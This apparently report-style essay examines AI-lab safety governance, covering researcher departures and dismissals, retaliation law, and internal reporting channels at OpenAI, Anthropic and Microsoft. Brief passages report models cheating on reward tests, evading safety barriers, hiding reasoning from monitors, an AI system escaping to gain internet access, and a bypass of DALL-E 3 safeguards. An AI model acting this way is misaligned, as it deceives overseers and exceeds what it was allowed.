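The mission alignment team is a weaker case. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) said the team existed to keep OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values, which would make its end alarming. But Platformer, which broke the story, said the team's purpose was to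 promote the company's mission, and OpenAI called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand that mission. Their description is more plausible, since none of these accounts gives the team any part in testing or approving models. Its loss is regrettable because it might have reminded OpenAI of its principles, but it was not a check on the company's launches.

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 more directly affected people who have a part in launches. In July the company put its safety teams under Amelia Glaese, who became vice president of both research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the reorganization as the second such merger in less than two years.

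The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. Both agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyberattack risks. Nobody seems to have lost a job, but according to The Next Web, the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to a narrower post after about five months. The outlet worries mainly that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. It also gives a good argument for the change, which is that warnings can pile up unread in a central team, while an evaluator who works beside the engineers can get a fault fixed.

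That argument is strongest for faults the engineers would like to fix anyway, and weaker for findings that would delay their product. Glaese, who now runs both research and safety, can stop a training run herself, and in August she told staff that some of their work would have to wait for new safeguards. But when research and safety goals conflict, she decides between them alone, whereas separate heads would have had to argue their cases in front of someone else. OpenAI has not said how much computing power the evaluators kept, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the change strengthened or weakened them.

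### Leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think their organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people complain for longer before they go. Managers have a reason to listen to these complaints because they might lose the people making them. But the people who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. Hirschman thought this helped explain why Nigeria's railways stayed bad, since their most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

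Staying in an organization to object can also fail. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the American government and became its accepted dissenters. Their colleagues knew what they would say and could discount it in advance.

AI researchers can also leave and tell the public why. OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged this by threatening departing employees' savings if they kept the right to speak. Three researchers who did speak out gave very different reasons for leaving.

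In May 2024 Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He said he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do. Leike's criticism has lasted, and Florida now quotes one of his internal emails in its lawsuit. But he made the criticism as he was leaving, so he could no longer raise it with OpenAI's leaders in meetings.

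Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people tell the chatbot about their medical fears and private troubles, and that advertising based on what they say could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She did not think all advertising was wrong. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig objected to a business decision that the company had already announced, and the test went ahead. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher announced his departure on the day she resigned, in part to write poetry.

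Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that the race would force companies to cut corners. He did not claim that anyone had suppressed a safety finding. He gave up his Anthropic shares, which would have begun to vest two months later. That is good evidence that he was sincere, though he still held shares in OpenAI, a competitor.

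His resignation had the largest immediate public effect of the three, though his charge against his employer was the least specific. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said it had always acknowledged both the dangers and the benefits of AI. It has also argued for legally enforceable ways for companies to coordinate their releases, and eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* notes that Coxon wanted something similar.

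Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him publicly and kept working at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to control superintelligent systems. This counts against the idea that Anthropic silences everyone who is worried. But Hubinger also said the company was trying its best, and its leaders often give similar warnings. A better test would be whether an employee could say publicly, a week before a particular model's launch, that it was not ready.

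### What departures can show

When safety researchers leave, the public may learn things it would not otherwise have known, but the company loses people who could have objected to its next launch. By August 2026, those who had left OpenAI that year included Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams (Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026)). A successor may be just as willing to object, but will need time to learn the product and win the trust of the people she has to persuade. If she has seen her predecessors leave in frustration, she may also doubt that objecting is worth the trouble.

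A long list of departures is weak evidence of suppression. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by mid-August, including the heads of sales and operations as well as safety staff. People leave jobs because of illness, boredom or a better offer, and some leave because they lost an argument that the company handled fairly. After several earlier safety researchers left, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the company agreed "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial. To show that this debate was a sham, a critic would need to identify a finding that somebody blocked or a person who was penalized for reporting one. The absence of public complaints also proves little, because the exit agreement shows that former employees may have had financial reasons to keep quiet.

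### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported a much broader complaint, from people who had mostly not left. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful new models, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos para lanzarlos* (2026). Some thought the problem was fixable. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, or to keep future ones for internal use.

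The sources had two technical worries. The first was that more capable models had become better at cheating during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. The models would cheat even if that meant getting around safety barriers. The second was that researchers were losing a way to supervise models, which was to read their step-by-step reasoning. The newest models showed less of it and sometimes gave false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, a safety evaluator may get a reassuring result because the model has misled her, even if no manager has altered her report.

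Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* noted that Axios had not named these employees or reported any response from executives to that charge. The companies did answer the broader warning. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. As an example, it said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. It had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its systems exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

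Anthropic's first point is a good one because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before their release. But it is an argument for more caution during training, so it is not really an answer to the employees who wanted training to stop.

Two dozen sources are enough to show that the disagreement was real, but they are not a survey, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also describes disagreement about what to do next, but does not report that either company hid a finding or punished anyone for one. The warnings are therefore evidence that staff were frightened, but not that the companies suppressed them.

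The sources' anonymity is harder to interpret. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to regulate the speed of AI development but not for an immediate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. Criticising one's own employer over a secret model is much riskier, and confidentiality agreements would explain the anonymity even if neither company had ever retaliated against a critic. Representative Greg Casar said that the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm; those employees would have to give their names to testify publicly.

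## Dismissals and the problem of proving the reason

When a company dismisses an employee who has criticised it, the employee often says the criticism was the reason, and the company gives another. Both may be telling the truth, though outsiders try to decide between them. The employee may have broken a confidentiality rule, and her manager may have been glad of the excuse to dismiss her.

The employer holds most of the evidence, including the investigators' notes, the messages between managers and the files on other people who broke the rule the employee is accused of breaking. The employee usually loses access to her work email on the day she leaves, and may have only her memory of a short meeting. An employer can have decent reasons for keeping quiet, since publishing personnel details might invade her privacy or give her grounds to sue. But silence protects the employer equally well whether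 its reason for dismissing her was good or bad.

A pretext is a stated reason that conceals the real one. It may be a false accusation, or a true one so minor that the company would have ignored it in anyone else. But a company may also sincerely and mistakenly believe that an employee leaked something. American courts generally ask whether the employer honestly believed the reason it gave, so an innocent employee can fail to prove pretext.

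### But-for causes and contributing factors

A but-for cause of a dismissal is something without which the dismissal would not have happened, and there can be more than one. Suppose a company tolerates critics with clean records and forgives small breaches by people it likes, but fires an evaluator who has both criticized it and broken a minor rule. She would have kept her job if she had never objected, or if she had never broken the rule. The company can therefore truthfully say that it fired her for the breach, even though her criticism was also a but-for cause.

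A contributing factor is something that helped to bring the decision about, alone or together with other things. It need not have been decisive.

In many American retaliation cases, the burden of persuasion stays with the employee, who has less evidence than the employer. Courts in these cases follow a sequence that the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The employee first shows facts that suggest retaliation, for example that her manager knew she had complained and fired her soon afterwards. The employer must then state a legitimate reason but does not have to prove it. Finally, the employee has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext and, under many laws, that her complaint was a but-for cause.

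The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report certain kinds of fraud at publicly traded companies, shifts much of the burden of proving the reason for a dismissal to the employer. The employee has to show only that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Few warnings about AI would qualify as reports of fraud, but other laws use the same test, including California's general whistleblower statute, as the state's highest court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022).

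A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of standard matters. An evaluator makes a protected disclosure about a chatbot. Six weeks later, her company discovers that she emailed an unpublished test set to her personal account, breaking a written rule, and fires her. Her manager mentions the breach in a message to human resources and adds that she has been a headache since the chatbot report. The company had fired six of ten earlier employees who broke the same rule and warned the other four. The jury concludes that there is a 60% chance the company would have fired her for the breach alone.

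If she has to prove that her report was a but-for cause, she loses, because the jury thinks there is only a 40% chance that she would have kept her job without the report, and she needs more than 50%. Under the contributing-factor standard, she wins on the same facts. The manager's message is enough to show that her report played some part. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, and a 60% chance falls short of that.

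The company's past practice can change the result under either standard. If it had fired all ten earlier rule-breakers, it would probably win under both, despite the manager's message. If it had fired only one, the dismissed employee would probably win under both.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee suing under Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove that the employer intended to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, a Swiss bank, and regulations required him to certify that his reports contained his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to skew them. UBS then fired him and said it was cutting costs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court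 rejected that requirement, though Murray still had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal.

Under *Murray*, good intentions are not a defence. This matters because managers who push a critic out often feel no hostility. A product chief, for example, may sincerely believe that an evaluator would be happier elsewhere, but only because she keeps raising the same concern.

In February 2025 the appeals court ordered a new trial in Murray's case on a different ground. The trial judge had let the jurors count anything that "tended to affect" the decision, but the law required that Murray's report actually contributed to it.

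These rules make it riskier to dismiss a bad employee who has just filed a complaint, and an employer might object that such employees can file complaints to protect themselves. But a company has a good defense in court if it has punished the same breach in the same way before and kept records of it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI, after an internal investigation, had dismissed researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had worked with it before moving to research on reasoning.

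Aschenbrenner has since said that he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's secrets were poorly protected against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing it. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that, before dismissing him, the company also questioned him at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done when the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023.

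Aschenbrenner says the leak was only a harmless brainstorming document that he shared with three outside researchers (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had checked it for sensitive material and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. OpenAI maintains that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

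Both sides accept that a document left the company. They disagree about whether that was a serious breach and whether OpenAI would have fired someone else for it. Izmailov's dismissal would support OpenAI's account if he had committed a similar breach and had never annoyed the leadership, but neither point is established.

The alleged warning deserves more attention than the dismissal. If the HR department reprimanded Aschenbrenner for taking a security concern to the board, that was suppression, because the directors were responsible for overseeing the company. It would still be suppression even if OpenAI later had a good reason to fire him.

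### Ryan Beiermeister and adult mode

Ryan Beiermeister was the vice president who led OpenAI's product policy team, which wrote the rules on what people could use the company's products for. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to verified adults. The company planned to launch the feature, known as adult mode, in December but then postponed it until early 2026.

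*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that Beiermeister had opposed OpenAI's plan to allow adult material. She had told colleagues that the plan could harm users, that OpenAI did not block child-exploitation content well enough, and that it could not reliably keep adult material away from teenagers. OpenAI had fired her in early January, after a leave of absence, saying she had committed sex discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

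The charge against Beiermeister is unrelated to her criticism, so the two should be easier to separate than in Aschenbrenner's case. It would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the investigators knew or cared about her views on adult mode. If the colleague complained before she objected, the complaint would be hard to explain as a reaction to her objections. An investigation run by the executives who wanted the feature would be much more suspicious. The company also had a duty to take a complaint of discrimination seriously, whoever the accused was.

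The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI postponed adult mode again in March 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely, after staff and investors had expressed concern about it. The critic it had fired was evidently not alone in her doubts. But the reversal doesn't show why she was fired, because a company can come to agree with a critic whether it fired her for her view or for something else. OpenAI's treatment of the other objectors would be better evidence. If they had argued as forcefully as she did and kept their jobs, that would weaken the claim that OpenAI fired her for opposing the feature.

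### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company was about disclosure and outside oversight, and no single product's release depended on it. Korbak and Balesni worked on keeping a model's chain of thought, its written step-by-step reasoning, readable enough for people to catch the model misbehaving. Before joining OpenAI, they were lead authors on a 2025 paper on the subject, which Wang co-authored.

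The most detailed account comes from a *Wall Street Journal* story, which appeared in India as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Together with other reports, it gives this order of events:

- Summer 2026: Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid designs which write down less of their reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
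- August: Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Meanwhile Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, which had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.
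- 1 September: The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
- September: OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
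- About 1 October: Roughly a week after inspecting the phones, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The *Journal* broke the news on 1 October, which Free Press Journal also gives as the date of the dismissals.
- 8 October: The researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. A research leader had already told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with its recommendations (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).
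- 9 October: OpenAI defended the dismissals in public.
- 29 October: Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the case and asked for answers by 13 November.
- 16 November: OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. The three researchers criticised the terms.

OpenAI gave the researchers separate reasons for firing them, and they say it put none of those reasons in writing. Korbak says the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He calls the firings "pretextual". He and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders mentioned the disappearing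 messages.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly reading an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had given her access for recruiting work. She says the technical staff never acted on her request to remove that access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody what the message contained.

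All three deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time".

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's public reply, which described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and KJZZ reported the company's claim that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has said repeatedly that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

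The three reasons do not contradict one another, since each person could have committed a different breach. The reason given in Wang's case is still puzzling, because an OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with her access to the mailbox. Perhaps it objected to what she did with something she read there, but it has not said so, which leaves the charge vague and very hard to rebut.

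The evidence from before the dismissals supports OpenAI more than the company's own statements do. All three had publicly criticised the industry while working at OpenAI. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say it, according to thezvi. In the summer, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. OpenAI did not fire everyone who held such views, so public dissent alone is a poor explanation for the dismissals.

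The researchers have a better case if OpenAI's real objection was to their contacts with outsiders. The two accounts are similar on this point. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled information, and at least two of them say it objected to their dealings with outside safety groups. The dispute therefore depends largely on what they shared and whether they had permission to share it.

Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress have asked what the three dismissed employees shared, with whom, why OpenAI could fire them for it, and whether it has fired others for raising concerns (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the newest models were not being properly monitored in testing. The executives reportedly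 replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the executives overrode a safety concern, quite possibly wrongly, but Constantin does not say whether either employee was among the three who lost their jobs.

### Why OpenAI guards its designs

A model's design can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and OpenAI had particular reasons to worry about losing its own. Shortly before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic had a similar concern when it promised METR's staff access like that of its own employees. It excluded model architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak.

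There is even a safety argument for keeping this design secret. Pachocki said he was worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A leak showing that less readable reasoning makes a model stronger could encourage that race, whatever the leaker intended.

Disappearing messages made the inquiry harder for both sides. Korbak told the *Journal* that they are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and many careful people do use them. An investigator looking for a leak finds an empty chat with the suspected recipient, and an innocent employee can't produce the messages that would clear her. A company can reasonably forbid disappearing messages for its business, but it should not treat an empty chat as proof of a leak.

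This case is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. An evaluator who discovers that a new design hides more of a model's reasoning cannot explain the danger to an outsider without revealing something about the design. If the company wants to keep the design secret and also have outsiders check the danger, it has to tell its staff what they may share and with whom. Otherwise staff have to guess, and they may not learn that they guessed wrong until they are fired.

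Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations and that there probably should not be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. Its security staff questioned others in the leak inquiry. If one of them had also exchanged disappearing messages with an outsider and kept his job, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. If OpenAI had fired someone who had never criticized the company for a similar breach, that would support its account much more than another statement about trust.

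The timing of the dismissals does little to show the reason for them. They came a month after the leak, which fits OpenAI's account, and about five weeks after METR's embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack, which fits the researchers' account. Balesni adds that in the week he left, he heard outside evaluators negotiating for slightly more access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise (quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI had inspected the phones about a week before it fired him, so his question probably did not start the inquiry, though it could have affected the outcome. It would be more revealing to know when a manager first suggested dismissing any of the three. If that happened in August, before the leak, it would badly damage OpenAI's case.

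OpenAI could publish its written rules without disclosing anything private about the researchers. The company says its policies were clear, while the researchers say that normal conduct suddenly became a ground for dismissal. The spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, which could mean that a rule prohibited it or only that nobody had discussed it. She also said Signal use was not the sole reason for the firings, so the rules on other conduct matter too.

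Prior authorisation might settle part of the case. The researchers say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. A message giving Balesni permission to speak to Greenblatt would largely answer the complaint that they spoke at all, but it would not necessarily cover every subject or every app. Greenblatt was helping METR with its investigation while also campaigning for a policy on model design, so Korbak could have had permission to discuss the attack with him but not Astra's design.

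An independent reviewer could examine all of this without making it public. The directors could hire an outside lawyer who does no other work for OpenAI, give her the whole investigation file, let the researchers respond to it and publish her conclusion. OpenAI has said it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that the company may have sound legal and ethical reasons for saying little. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold the details from the researchers, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

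Such a review might also find an honest mistake. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished the explanation was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That seems quite possible after the summer OpenAI had just had. In that case, the researchers would be innocent and OpenAI would be sincere in denying that it punished them for their views.

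### What happens to employees who blow the whistle

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how whistleblowers fare. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases where an employee exposed the fraud and the employee's name was known, the employee alleged that the company had fired her, forced her to quit or significantly changed her responsibilities.

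That figure is alarming, but it rests on the allegations of a few dozen people at most. The study covers only frauds that became public, so it leaves out employees whose companies quietly fixed the problem and thanked them for reporting it, as well as those fired before anyone outside had heard of the fraud. Companies caught in large frauds also tend to shrink or collapse, so some employees in the sample would have lost their jobs anyway. And fraud is usually illegal, whereas many AI safety concerns are about lawful products.

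The figure measures how often known whistleblowers said they had suffered, so it cannot give the probability that a particular dismissed critic is right about why she lost her job. Estimating that probability would also require knowing how often companies dismiss employees who never criticised anything.

Even so, an employee deciding whether to speak up may reasonably find the firings discouraging, whether or not she knows why OpenAI fired her colleagues. Vague reasons can frighten her more than specific ones. If OpenAI had said that it fired someone for sending a design document to a rival, other employees would know what to avoid, but if it says only that someone broke its trust while working with outsiders, a cautious employee may avoid outsiders altogether.

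Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warned that the firings would discourage any dissent by employees (thezvi). Both Korbak and Mishkin have left the company, and Korbak has an obvious interest in the dispute. Current employees could give better evidence, but the most frightened are the least likely to give it. OpenAI says it has spirited and highly critical debates about safety every day.

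The anonymous warnings that Axios reported in late November, less than two months after the dismissals, show that fear did not silence everyone.

Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell outside evaluators "what's really going on". This may especially affect the evaluators who began work in November because, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, OpenAI chooses which staff some of them can speak to. The three researchers asked OpenAI in their letter to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without reopening their cases or revealing anything about its models, and its staff would no longer have to infer the rules from who had been fired.

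## Reporting channels inside the company

A reporting channel is a defined way for employees to raise a concern with someone who has the duty and power to examine it. Most large companies already run a hotline for fraud and harassment, but these hotlines are poorly suited to safety findings, because such findings often concern a lawful decision that a senior person made in good faith.

### From report to outcome

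Suppose again that an evaluator finds a chatbot encouraging delusional users to stop taking their medication, and that her manager leaves the finding out of the launch report. She writes to the company's reporting channel and gets a case number. The channel should accept any safety concern, even one that involves no broken rule. Otherwise each department can decide that the problem belongs to another, and nobody examines it.

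The person who receives an employee's report removes her name and any identifying details before passing it on. This makes it harder for her manager to punish her, and colleagues who trust the arrangement are more likely to use it.

The person who examines a complaint about an omitted finding should work outside the product's management line. Otherwise, the manager who omitted the finding may be the one who judges whether that was right. The examiner also needs enough technical knowledge to understand the finding, or the authority to hire someone who has it.

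A deadline for answering internal reports stops the company from using delay to avoid dealing with a concern. When a product is about to launch, the deadline should depend on the launch date, because a reply within 30 days is useless if the chatbot is released in ten. If the person examining the report cannot finish in time, she should be able to ask the company to postpone the launch.

When the examiner finishes reviewing a complaint, she tells the evaluator who made it what she concluded and why. An evaluator who hears nothing will reasonably assume that nothing happened, and cannot correct a misunderstanding. A complaint about the chief executive goes to the board, so that he cannot close a case against himself. A complaint also goes to the board if he rejects the examiner's conclusion about a serious danger.

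Finally, someone checks later whether the evaluator has suffered for her report. This check should cover at least her next appraisal and pay review, since a manager can wait and use them to punish her discreetly.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried several reporting channels in turn. In late 2023, during what he calls independent research, he found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator. DALL-E 3 also powered Microsoft's Copilot Designer, which the public was already using.

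On 1 December, a Microsoft AI engineer told his leadership team about a problem with DALL-E 3, and they asked him to report it to Microsoft's security incident system as well. The security staff replied the same day that they watched for threats to the company's network and accounts, and that he should try OpenAI's website. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*, the reply ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and received no reply.

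Five days later he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. He says his manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the letter immediately and would email him the reasons. He deleted the letter but says he never received them.

In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. Microsoft responded that it had investigated his report and that his technique did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said the technique did not bypass its safety systems either. As GeekWire reported them, the two statements did not address the deleted letter.

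By then Jones also had a broader complaint, which these replies did not address. He said Copilot Designer produced harmful images even when nobody was trying to get around its safeguards. The prompt "car accident", for example, had produced a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. OpenAI had disclosed that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes sexualised women in response to innocent prompts. In February Jones posted on an internal forum asking Microsoft to withdraw the product temporarily, and the post drew more than 70,000 views. He also suggested warning users and changing the Android app's age rating from "Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

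On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, and to a committee of Microsoft's board. In the letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), he described the company's channel for AI problems as an email address that reached five employees. He received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. He also wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office behind this address did not forward reports about the product to the team responsible for it. If so, an employee could report a fault correctly and the report might never reach anyone who could fix it.

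The FTC confirmed receiving the Microsoft whistleblower's letter but declined to comment further, according to *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024). Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", although he had already used at least two.

Microsoft then blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about, including "pro choice" and requests for children with assault rifles. The image generator could still produce violent car-crash scenes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). A Microsoft spokesperson said the company continually adjusted its filters. That may be true, but these changes came only after Jones had complained internally for three months and his letters had become public.

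Microsoft never withdrew the product, and Jones kept his job, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. AIWI found no public information on whether the FTC or the board acted on his requests.

The security team had a defensible reason for closing the case, since image generation was outside its remit. But it sent Jones to another company instead of to a colleague, so nobody at Microsoft had to follow up his report. The deletion of his letter is more serious. Microsoft could reasonably object to an employee publicising an unrepaired flaw in a partner's product, although he had not explained how to exploit it. If Microsoft gave the letter to OpenAI's directors privately, the deletion did little to stop his warning, but Jones says he does not know whether Microsoft passed it on. If it did not, Microsoft silenced him, because he was trying to warn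 those directors, and sharing his feedback with someone else at OpenAI would not have been a substitute.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI publishes its full policy on raising concerns, but less is public about the other companies' policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reviewed what several companies had published by November 2025. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, also published answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The table combines these sources with OpenAI's 2026 policy, a later review of Anthropic's policy, and the wording of Microsoft's AI framework.

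| Company | Who may report | Anonymity | Who receives reports | Retaliation | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, contractors and others working for it | Anonymous hotline | Compliance team, which can refer safety concerns to a board committee | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolation | Policy is public |
| Anthropic | Employees and directors, apparently also research partners; says it protects contractors | Anonymous reporting tool | Responsible Scaling Officer, or directors if the report is about the officer | Forbidden, with a procedure for investigating claims | Policies on other misconduct |
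| Google DeepMind | Employees and contractors | Anonymous, with technical protection | Directors, ethics officer, compliance, legal or HR | Forbidden, with seven forms named | Detailed internal policies |
| Meta | Employees; contractors unclear | Hotline; anonymity unclear | Channels listed in its code of conduct | Forbidden | Whistleblower and complaint policy |
| Microsoft | Employees; contractors unclear | Optional | Existing company channels | Protection promised | Who examines AI concerns is unclear |
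| xAI | Employees; contractors unclear | Allowed, but no technical protection specified | Managers, legal or HR | Forbidden in general terms | Whole policy |

The unpublished policies may have changed since November 2025, not least because California now requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal process.

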